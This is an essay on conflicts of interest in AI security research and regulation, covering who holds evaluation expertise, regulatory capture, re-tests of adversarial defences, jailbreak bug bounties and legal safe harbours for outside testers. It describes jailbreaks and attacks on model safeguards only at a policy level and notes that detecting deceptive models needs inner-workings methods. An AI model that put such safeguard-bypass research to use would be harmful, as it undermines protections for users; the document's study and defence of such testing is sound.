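# Conflicts of interest in AI security research and the expertise needed to regulate AI

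## What expertise regulation needs and how a stake can bias it

AI security is the study of how people can attack or misuse artificial intelligence (AI) systems, how the systems can fail without an attacker, and how to protect against both. The most capable systems come from a few frontier companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which train large neural networks. These are programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings tuned on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Governments have begun to write rules for the companies, and somebody has to judge whether a company's claims about the safety of its models are correct. Many of the people who could judge these claims work for the companies, used to work for them, or rely on them for money or access to the models.

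### Kinds of knowledge

In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Montreal institute Mila, von Knebel writes that the expertise needed to govern frontier technology is almost entirely inside the firms that regulators would oversee. This is roughly true of some of that expertise but wrong about the rest.

Start with how developers train models and what goes on inside them. Universities teach the principles, and anyone with enough computing power can open up a model whose developer has released its weights, the numerical settings just mentioned. Nobody outside can learn in this way how a company made a particular unreleased model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, use the term "upstream information" for what the developer holds: training data and design methods, testing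 protocols, error rates from before release, the safeguards around the model. Over the past decade the leading research has moved from mostly universities to mostly companies, and the companies have become less open about their best systems, as *Audit Cards* (2025) records. How much this matters depends on the test. Some questions need only black-box access, which lets a tester send inputs and read outputs. Others, such as whether a model behaves deceptively, are hard to settle without methods that examine its inner workings, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*

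Adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack and defend machine-learning systems, is easier to learn outside AI companies. A student can take an open model and look for prompts that get past its refusals, or add training examples that give it a hidden behaviour. Closed models are harder to practise on. Researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* A good attack may also take many attempts against one particular model, and a tester with a few days' access can make fewer of them than an engineer who has had months.

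Expertise in the remaining fields depends little on the frontier companies. People learn ordinary computer security in banks, armies and software firms. It protects the servers and accounts through which a thief might steal a model. Biology matters because a model might help someone make a pathogen, and writing even simple test questions can require a virologist. Governments can have an advantage over the companies here, since some of the relevant data are classified. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating this advantage, because testers do not need a security clearance to measure how well a model helps with laboratory troubleshooting. Auditing requires people who can plan an examination, interview staff, weigh records and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators could demonstrate these skills through proficiency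 tests like those that forensic laboratories use.

Even an expert in computer security cannot tell whether a company's servers are safe without seeing its systems and logs. The same is more or less true of every field above. A regulator can get skill by hiring or training people, but it has to get access from the company, by consent or by legal order.

### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

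A conflict of interest exists when a person's money, job prospects, loyalties or access could bias a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. In medicine, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* separates a primary interest, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research, from a secondary one, such as income, promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. The conflict is the risk that the secondary interest will have too much influence on judgements about the primary one. Policies focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, not because it corrupts more.

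The National Academies give two reasons why people with a conflict of interest can't simply be judged by their actual decisions, as they often ask to be. Outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives, and those who depend on a decision often cannot judge its merits, or can do so only after the damage is done. Saying that someone has a conflict therefore describes their situation, not their character. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes argue that agencies should hire more technologists, from both companies and universities, so that the agencies can adapt their rules to AI. Nay runs an AI company, Norm Ai, and Paredes, a former commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, works there. Both therefore have a conflict of interest on this question, though they may well be right.

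A conflict of obligation, unlike a conflict of interest, is between two legitimate duties. For example, an evaluator who finds that a model gives useful instructions for a weapon has a duty to inform the public and a duty not to spread the instructions. The evaluator may be right to leave out the details, but this can be hard to distinguish from leaving them out to spare a company embarrassment.

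Regulatory capture describes a policy rather than a person. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) requires both an outcome against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers that produced it. A bad law that legislators wrote without any help from companies therefore doesn't count, and neither does a good rule that a company persuaded a government to adopt. Capture can make regulation either stricter or weaker. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms welcome strict rules that keep newcomers out, but a firm that blocks a useful rule through lobbying fits the definition equally well. Capture doesn't require corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes. Critics of the frontier companies can have a stake too. The same paper notes that lawyers, teachers,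 doctors and media companies also have incomes to protect from AI.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test for capture. They require an account of the public interest that could be proved wrong, evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have caused part of it. They concede that this test will miss some real cases, but think that finding capture where there is none is a far more common error. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but doesn't eliminate it, so the regulation should be repaired rather than repealed.

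The public interest is hard to identify. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes to infer it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works poorly for frontier AI in the United States, where the federal measures that Kalkar and colleagues list are still bills and drafts.

### Interviews with 17 policy experts

Most influence on policy happens in private, so Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had observed it. The interviews took place online in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees, mostly American with a few from Europe, included a serving and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of a grant-making foundation, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry can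 influence policy, could add to it, and said which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems, measures and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, hearings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers, for instance through funding, who then influence policymakers |
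| Information management | 9 | Choosing what to disclose and what to withhold |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Policymakers deferring to people they regard as experts or as important |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing journalists and what they publish |

Several of these rows involve technical knowledge. One interviewee, who had worked in Congress, said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have better numbers and officials feel outmatched. Another described executives who dismiss outside experts as out of date and praise "the builders", who supposedly know from experience that there is little to fear. The former congressional staffer also recalled witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange who gave Congress real help but mixed it with points that suited their employer. This seems the most realistic example of the problem, because people who need such help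 are poorly equipped to tell it apart from the points that serve the employer.

Still, the counts show what a small, non-random sample of observers thought important, not how well any of the channels worked. Showing interviewees a list of channels probably prompted some of their answers. Most did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They usually feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors.

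### Whether regulators can do without the builders

The best argument for relying on developers' expertise is that a test can miss a dangerous ability that a more skilled tester might have found. Developers know their own models best, and some of them claim, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), that this lets them get better performance out of a model under test. If they are right, an honest evaluation by less practised outsiders can be falsely reassuring. Von Knebel adds that regulators who fall behind the technology can no longer ask the critical questions, and that perhaps only people close to its development can foresee new risks.

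Excluding everyone with a tie to the industry would also leave few people to choose from. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls a blanket ban on people with past connections to developers impractical and undesirable for this reason, and prefers disclosing and managing conflicts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many frontier experts own shares in the companies. Evidence on the revolving door, the movement of staff between companies and the bodies that oversee them, is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which industry preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, but also evidence that commissioners who later joined industry grew friendlier to it in their last year in office.

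But much of the builders' advantage is access, which a legislature can order a company to share. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest special research interfaces, work on the company's own premises and legal duties to admit particular testers. They also expect that public bodies can build up expertise over time if they have the money. There are also capable people outside the companies. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, although reviewing research is easier for outsiders than testing an unreleased model. Builders also lack information on how a system behaves in a hospital or a benefits office. That information lies with the organisation using the system, and Kalkar and colleagues report that often nobody collects it.

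*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that AI companies should not judge their own systems, just as companies do not audit their own accounts and drug makers do not approve their own drugs. It grants, however, that regulators rarely have the knowledge to design the tests. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) drew lessons from nine evaluation regimes in other industries. Where risks were high and information sensitive, government bodies, or private ones that government had appointed, tended to take a larger part in testing and judging, though too large a public role could make a regime less efficient. Hiring evaluators from the builders' circle can bias judgment more subtly, since Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of people who share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. A whole team may therefore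 overlook the same thing even if nobody has been bribed.

Both sides accept that regulators need the builders' models, records and explanations. They disagree about whether people without a stake can become skilled enough to check what the builders tell them, especially when the job is to draw out a new model's abilities. General argument will not settle that question, and the answer may differ for biology and for the inner workings of a network.

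### What a critical report costs its author

The following example is invented. An evaluator has a contract with a frontier company worth $1 million a year. With a favourable report it sees a 10% chance of losing the contract; with a critical one, 40%. The expected cost of the critical report is the rise in that chance multiplied by what is at risk:

(0.40 − 0.10) × $1,000,000 = $300,000

The evaluator's own estimate is enough to create the pressure, even though nobody has offered a bribe or made a threat and the company may not intend to punish anyone. Without leading to a false report, the pressure can affect small choices, such as whether to run one more test or to write "limited evidence" where "some evidence" would do. The calculation covers a single year and treats the whole fee as gain, so an evaluator with other customers waiting would lose less and one hoping for a long relationship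 would lose more. If a reputation for candour brought in new work worth over $300,000, the evaluator would have a financial incentive to be candid.

An evaluator that takes nothing from the company can have the same financial stake. For example, it might live on $1 million a year in grants that will continue only while it can test new models. If a critical report raises its chance of losing access from 10% to 40%, the expected cost is again $300,000. Even with no grants at stake, an evaluator would be risking its staff's ability to do their work. Adan and colleagues include this risk in their definition of independence. They ask whether an evaluator can conduct hostile tests without endangering its access, and they count free computing credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control because the provider can withdraw them.

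If evaluators were paid from a common fund, they would no longer depend on developers for contracts, but they would still depend on them for access to models. Guaranteeing evaluators access to the next model would solve the access problem but leave them dependent on developers for contracts.

### Five questions for every case

According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier companies currently control most of what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. The cases that follow differ on each of these points, but the same five questions apply to all of them, whether the case concerns a company, a critic, an evaluator or a government.

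1. Who had the knowledge? The answer should keep skill apart from possession of the models and records.
2. Who paid? Shares, grants, computing credits and the prospect of a job count along with fees.
3. Who controlled access? It matters whether the company could refuse or withdraw it, and whether the evaluator needed it again.
4. Who decided what was published? This includes redaction, the removal of material from a report before publication, and the reasons for it.
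5. What followed an unwelcome finding? The evaluator may have lost work or access, the company may have changed something, or nothing may have happened at all.

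## Who researches the security of neural networks

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of adversarial machine learning, dates the field's first work to 2004, when researchers studied how a spammer could alter a message to get it past a simple spam filter. Other researchers then classified attacks by when they happen. An attacker can tamper with the data a system learns from or, like the spammer, with the inputs to the finished system.

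Neural networks became the main target about a decade later. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues, and separately Biggio and colleagues, published papers on what researchers now call adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The change must be small by some agreed measure. For images, a common limit lets each pixel change by at most 8/256 of its range, which is hard to see. According to *Wild Patterns*, researchers who took up the subject at this point often rediscovered what earlier work had explored, and there were misconceptions about how to evaluate the security of a learning system.

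### Inventors who test their own defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually also carry out the attacks that test it. They have reason to hope the attacks fail, because a successful one could keep their paper from being published. This is a conflict of interest even when they work at a university and no company pays them.

Even honest inventors can be misled about how secure their own defenses are. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a critic needs only one attack that works, while an inventor has to show that no attack can. An inventor who tries several attacks and sees them all fail has therefore shown little about whether the defense is secure.

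Athalye was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the other two were at the University of California, Berkeley. The three examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main conferences in machine learning. All nine were supposed to hold against an attacker who could see everything inside the network, and none came with a mathematical proof. They left out two defences with proofs and one with a weaker claim. Six of the nine failed completely and a seventh failed in part. Under attack, a network protected only by one of the six classified between 0% and 9% of images correctly, compared with 55% for the seventh.

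The re-test held the attacker to the limits each paper had set, so it was no harsher than the test the inventors had claimed to pass. The conference had accepted all nine papers, which suggests that its reviewers had not noticed the weak tests either. Inventors can still test their own defences well. One of the two defences that held up came from Madry and colleagues, who trained their network on adversarial examples. Its accuracy under the new attacks was only 47%, but this was consistent with their claims, and they had already run every check that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

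The defences in this case were public, so nobody controlled access to them. Three people at universities had the skill and the computers to test them, and published their findings and code. The findings were unwelcome to the inventors. Athalye and colleagues had also listed five warning signs that a defence only looks strong because the attack used to test it is not working properly, and had cautioned that the signs might miss some cases. According to Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence that their own defences were sound.

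*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers usually test defences for language models against fixed or weak attacks, and that stronger attacks get past these defences.

### Where the researchers work

The 2018 re-test had three authors, all at universities. The 2025 re-test had 14, of whom nine worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, three for small firms and two for universities (Northeastern and ETH Zurich). Two author lists can't represent the whole field, but few better figures are available. Nobody seems to have counted how many specialists in adversarial machine learning have left universities for companies.

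Across AI as a whole, 62.75% of people who completed a doctorate in the United States and Canada in 2024 went to industry and 31.59% to academia, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Government's share has stayed below 5% since at least 2010, which matters for regulators that hope to recruit their own experts. The flow towards companies may have peaked, however. The number of new doctorates rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and academia accounted for all of the growth.

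University researchers also still write many of the papers. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) looked at papers from leading AI conferences that companies and universities had produced together. The first author, who normally does most of the writing, came from a university in about 80% of them, up from half in 2010. This is weak evidence of who chose the topic or supplied the model, because a first author with a university address may well be a doctoral student spending a summer at the company. The models mostly come from companies, which produced 90% of notable ones by 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

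Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both re-tests, has explained his career moves in unusual detail. He joined Google's Brain research group in 2018, straight after his doctorate, and stayed when Google merged it into DeepMind. In March 2025 he left for Anthropic. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he writes that getting approval to publish had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through regardless of the rules. He thinks that research on flaws in machine learning should be open by default and that papers should not read like press releases or legal briefs. He says DeepMind's leadership disagreed. He praises his colleagues and managers but keeps the details of his complaints private, so outsiders cannot judge how strong they were.

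Instead of joining another company, Carlini could have taken a university post or started a nonprofit, for which he already had several potential funders. He turned both down mainly because at a company he could influence the design of a frontier model before its release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and a job is easier to quit than a nonprofit. Anthropic's staff had told him that they publish safety research because safety should not be a competitive advantage, but keep quiet about how they train better models. Carlini concedes that he received special treatment and that others might not get the same assurances, and he advises never trusting a company completely.

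This is one person's account of his former and current employers, so it is hardly neutral. But his main reason would apply to almost anyone in the field. Researchers who want to fix a flaw before the public encounters it have to work at the company that has the model, and that company can decide what they publish. When they share their expertise with government, they also do so as the company's employees. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted reports that Carlini was among the Anthropic staff meeting the US Commerce Department about export controls on the company's models.

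### What each group stands to gain

A company's own security researchers assess products the company sells, and many hold shares in the company. Their interests partly coincide with the public's, because finding a flaw before release saves the company trouble later. The conflict is greater over publication, because disclosing a flaw may embarrass the company and help its competitors. Employees who are very good at finding flaws can therefore still be unreliable sources on how many there are.

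Academics depend on the companies in less visible ways. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) collects the experiences of researchers who test models from outside. Some had the strong impression that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes, while applicants without connections might hear nothing. Researchers also had an incentive to study milder problems than they otherwise would, for example text rather than more provocative images, because they did not know how a company would react. The sample was informal and left out everyone who had been too worried to start. Students also have future jobs to consider, since most new doctoral graduates go to industry and a frontier company may be both the subject of a student's thesis and the best-paying employer in the field. On the other hand, academics can gain by exaggerating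 how serious a flaw is, because a successful attack on a famous model makes a good paper.

Security vendors have the most obvious stake, since they sell protection against the threats they report. Professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter founded Gray Swan, which offers one product that continuously attacks a customer's AI system and another that shields the system while it runs. Its third product, a public contest in which thousands of people try to break models, supplies new attacks to the other two. More alarming test results help sell the shield. That doesn't make the results wrong, and a vendor would presumably lose customers if its warnings proved unfounded. But Gray Swan also needs the goodwill of the companies that develop frontier models. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* notes that 11 recent system cards, the reports that developers publish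 about new models, name the firm as a security evaluator. Those developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Gray Swan therefore has a reason to overstate danger to customers who might buy the shield and to be lenient with customers whose models it evaluates.

Kolter himself has nearly all of these stakes. In 2023 his university team showed that an automated method could get past the safeguards of language models. He later joined OpenAI's board and leads its safety committee, which can halt the release of a model, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI introduced him as chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, and Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists him as co-founder and chief scientist. He therefore has a stake in a firm that evaluates the models his committee oversees. The usual remedy would be for him to recuse himself when Gray Swan's work comes up. A ban on everyone with a stake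 would have excluded him from the committee, though he knows as much as almost anyone about how such safeguards fail.

Frontier companies and their staff also invest in security firms. RunSybil, which uses AI agents to break into companies' software and find its weaknesses, raised $40 million in March 2026. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that RunSybil's co-founder Ari Herbert-Voss was OpenAI's first security hire. The investors included Google's Jeff Dean, people from OpenAI, and a fund that Anthropic runs with the venture firm Menlo Ventures. The investment shows how closely the two industries are connected, but it does not compromise any judgement of Anthropic's models, because RunSybil tests ordinary software rather than neural networks.

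### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a firm whose tools attack AI applications to find weaknesses before the applications reach customers. Promptfoo was two years old and had 23 employees. More than 350,000 developers had used its software, including teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies. OpenAI planned to build the tools into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents.

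Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the software would remain open source, meaning that anyone can read and reuse the code, and would keep supporting models from many providers. They expected to gain resources and a closer view of how OpenAI's models work. After the deal, Promptfoo's *Securing the Future of AI* described the firm as part of OpenAI and the software as still open source.

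Promptfoo is therefore no longer independent, though its main product is still available to everyone. Users who distrust OpenAI can inspect the tests and could maintain an older version themselves. But the people advising them at Promptfoo now have a stake in which model they choose. OpenAI pays the staff who decide which attacks to add next and how quickly to support a competitor's new model. Even if nobody rigs a test, the team may spend more time on the problems of OpenAI's customers.

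The loss to public oversight is probably modest, since Promptfoo mainly helped businesses check their own applications and did not assess frontier models. Losing a firm that did assess them would be more serious. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, counted 426 mergers and acquisitions in the security industry in 2025. Only 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before, and the count does not separate testing firms from others.

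### Who may test a model, and who may publish

In 2018, researchers could download the models they wanted to test. Most leading models now run on their developers' computers, and outsiders need an account to use them. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of the work that had helped outsiders discover flaws, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. A company could respond by closing the researcher's account without explanation or by going to court.

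The 23 authors knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the people concerned. In the one case they described publicly, an artist who reported that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem repeatedly lost access without warning and had to bear the cost. They also wrote that OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its rules, and that many researchers preferred Meta's Llama models because nobody can cut them off from weights they have already downloaded. Convenience therefore partly determines which models outsiders study.

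Companies do invite some testing. OpenAI vets and selects the members of its network of outside testers and decides what each works on, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI and Anthropic also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The terms vary widely with the kind of flaw. In the table below, a jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of questions.

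| Bounty programme in 2026 | What it covers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed, harmful biological information; up to $35,000 each | Application and a non-disclosure agreement; Anthropic must consent before participants publish any flaw, even a resolved one |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biosafety test; up to $50,000 each | Application and a non-disclosure agreement |
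| Anthropic, security | Flaws in its infrastructure and code; jailbreaks out of scope | Researchers should wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before disclosing a flaw |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, abuse of accounts; jailbreaks out of scope | Open to the public |

The programmes that pay for jailbreaks are the ones that require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some of this secrecy follows from the duty not to spread instructions for weapons, and participants in Anthropic's programme also receive test questions that would be dangerous if they leaked. Secrecy is less justified once the company has fixed the flaw, although the same jailbreak might still work on a competitor's model. Anthropic's agreement also covers facts that would help nobody build a weapon. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they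 took part, but they need permission to reveal anything else about it. For example, if someone found ten universal jailbreaks in a month, only Anthropic could decide whether to make that number public.

Flaws in ordinary software are often recorded publicly in the CVE list, an international catalogue that gives each flaw its own number. OpenAI assigns these numbers to security flaws in its products but excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour. Researchers who want to disclose a flaw responsibly may not know whom to tell. At an October 2024 workshop reported on by the blog Freedom to Tinker, Carlini said that software testing had settled rules for disclosure, but that for AI he simply wrote a paper and put it online. If hundreds of businesses have built the flawed model into their products, it is unclear whether he should warn only the developer or the businesses as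 well.

Companies can change such terms when enough people object. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives about 50 large organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in their own software. At first they had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 Anthropic allowed them to tell regulators, other companies and the public if they left time for repairs, as Quartz (2026) reported. Lawmakers had been pressing for the change, and Anthropic said that the partners had originally wanted the secrecy. The new terms don't apply to flaws that somebody finds in Mythos itself.

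### Legal protection for outside researchers

Outsiders who test a model without an invitation risk legal action as well as the loss of their accounts. In the United States, a company might sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of copyright law against getting round technical protections. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still bring their own lawsuits. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a firm that runs bug bounties for other companies, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all research on AI. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

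Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or their privacy, and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise to try not to penalise accounts used for such research, and to offer an appeal when they are penalised. They also proposed that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher has acted in good faith.

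Longpre and colleagues argue that malicious use would remain punishable even if criminals called themselves researchers, because protection would depend on what people did, which they would have to be able to justify afterwards. Universities or other trusted bodies could also vet applicants in advance, much as the University of Michigan has acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues admit that a company might choose only a few partners and leave out its sharpest critics. As researchers who test models, they would themselves benefit from the protection, though their stake is small beside a company's interest in controlling who examines its product.

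More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, then made the case to the US government, noting that Congress encourages bounties and protections for security research but not yet for research on AI safety. Before the original proposal was published, OpenAI saw a draft and extended its safe harbour to research on "model vulnerability" and academic research on model safety, though it remained unclear which activities this covered.

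In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard promise for AI research that any company can choose to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if somebody else does. The promise covers only the company's own systems, and HackerOne says it may not cover conduct such as copying a model to build a competing product. HackerOne earns money from bounty programmes, including Anthropic's, so it gains when more companies invite testing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

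Anthropic's security policy of May 2026 contains a safe harbour. The company promises not to sue over research that follows the policy, and says it will generally presume good faith in people who keep to the rules. But the safe harbour covers infrastructure and code, so it offers little to someone who studies how the model behaves. The policy also gives Anthropic "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, the same wording that Longpre and colleagues had objected to two years earlier.

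## University research and the evidence regulators read

Regulators who can't test a model themselves often rely on published research, and they may trust a university's findings more than a company's. But companies fund some university research, and their money could affect which questions professors study, what they conclude, what they publish, and who brings the results to a regulator.

### Company money at four universities

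Later accounts often report that 88% of AI faculty and 97% of AI ethics faculty at leading universities have had financial ties to large technology companies. Both figures come from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020). Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined the computer science departments of Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and the University of Toronto, which had 267 research professors on the tenure track. They searched websites and CVs for grants or awards, money for doctoral or postdoctoral training, and jobs from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted internships and consulting as jobs, and included ties of any age.

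| Professors | Tie | No tie | Unknown | Share with a tie, leaving out unknowns | Possible range for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| Working on AI | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56–93% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The familiar percentages leave out everyone whose records were too thin to classify. They are probably too high, because a single line about a Google award is enough to establish a tie, while ruling out all ties takes a complete CV. The AI row's figures for the four universities also don't add up to its total. Those for Stanford and Berkeley are identical to the figures for ethics faculty, so somebody probably copied them from the wrong table. The "ethics faculty" are computer scientists, not professional ethicists, who published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects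 of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Of the 33 who could be classified, 19 (58%) had received research money or an award directly from a company.

These ties are conflicts of interest at most, and some are very weak. Abdalla and Abdalla think that repeated friendly contact with companies leads people to adopt the companies' view of ethics, though they do not claim that a company scholarship consciously biases a professor ten years later. Their view is plausible, but they did not compare what professors with and without ties wrote, and could hardly have done so with only one untied professor in the ethics group. Mohamed Abdalla was once an intern at Google, which counts as a tie by the same criteria, and he still wrote a paper that is very critical of Google.

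The paper compares technology companies with the tobacco industry, which in 1954 set up a body to fund research on smoking and health. By 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was sound. But the people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and funded work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds. The public learned the motive only after lawsuits exposed internal documents.

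The tobacco case shows that a company can distort a field while paying for honest work, and that peer review doesn't prevent it, but it doesn't show that technology companies are doing the same. Abdalla and Abdalla have suggestive evidence, such as leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone", but they say they cannot prove intent without the kind of records that the tobacco lawsuits produced. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because colleagues who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research. It is also much easier to establish that smoking killed someone than that an algorithm damaged a democracy.

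### How a company can bias research without fraud

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a company can shape the evidence on its products even when every published result is true. Most of the examples come from social media.

The simplest way for a company to shape the evidence regulators read is to keep unwelcome findings private. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its apps and virtual-reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the children's privacy. A company can also publish only its successes. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts, but it was also falling on other platforms at the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues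 know of no paper in which Facebook reported a measure that had failed.

The design of a study can also favour one answer. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Meta's researchers relaxed this limit to 10% in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. In a study of the 2020 election, people who stayed off the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was 1.5%, but it rose to 7.6% after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, and the researchers reported no significant effect. The correction was good practice, but the looser standard in the study of benefits is a problem, because even the corrected election result would have counted as significant under it.

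A company can also influence a field by choosing whom to fund. If researchers already disagree about methods, it can fund those whose methods tend to produce results it likes, without interfering in their work. Drug companies did this in cardiology by funding scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe. Some of these scientists became prominent because of the funding. This kind of bias doesn't require anyone to change their mind, so it can exist even when a professor truthfully says that a grant never affected their views.

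Companies can choose who gets data. Meta let outside academics study its role in the 2020 election but required its approval for every experiment, which the project's independent observer called "independence by permission". During the study period, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content. This emerged only later, and the reviewers of the resulting paper did not know about it.

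These cases show that each method is possible, but not how common it is. The paper compares the more than 1,000 people Meta lists as recipients of its grants or fellowships with the 472 papers by independent academics in a publications database that acknowledge Meta's funding. The gap is hard to interpret as a measure of secrecy because the first figure counts people and the second counts papers, and some recipients may have published nothing from the grant. The examples also apply only partly to AI, because outsiders can question a chatbot and record its answers but cannot see how millions of other people use it.

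### Whether ties change the topic or the conclusion

A direct test for bias would compare what researchers with and without industry ties conclude about the same question. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite evidence from such comparisons in other fields that studies funded by makers of drugs and medical devices report greater effectiveness, and that scientists with tobacco industry funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for AI, and the closest studies examine research topics instead of conclusions.

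*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and related journals. The researchers searched public records for recent ties between the papers' 1,210 authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, counting funding, jobs and joint papers with employees. About half of the papers (49%) had at least one author with a tie, although only 21% of authors had one. The researchers sorted the papers into five topics and expected each topic to have a similar share of papers with ties if companies had no effect on topics. Three topics did, but papers with ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms.

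One would expect this if companies wanted attention on users rather than products. They may have persuaded researchers to change topics or funded people who already studied misinformation. The study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the team did not compare conclusions within a topic.

Company ties are common in AI research as well. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 27.65% of papers about language processing, the field that produced chatbots, had a company author, as did more than a third of those from 2024. The figure for the social media papers was 8%. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that company-funded papers increasingly cite one another and cite fewer papers without company funding.

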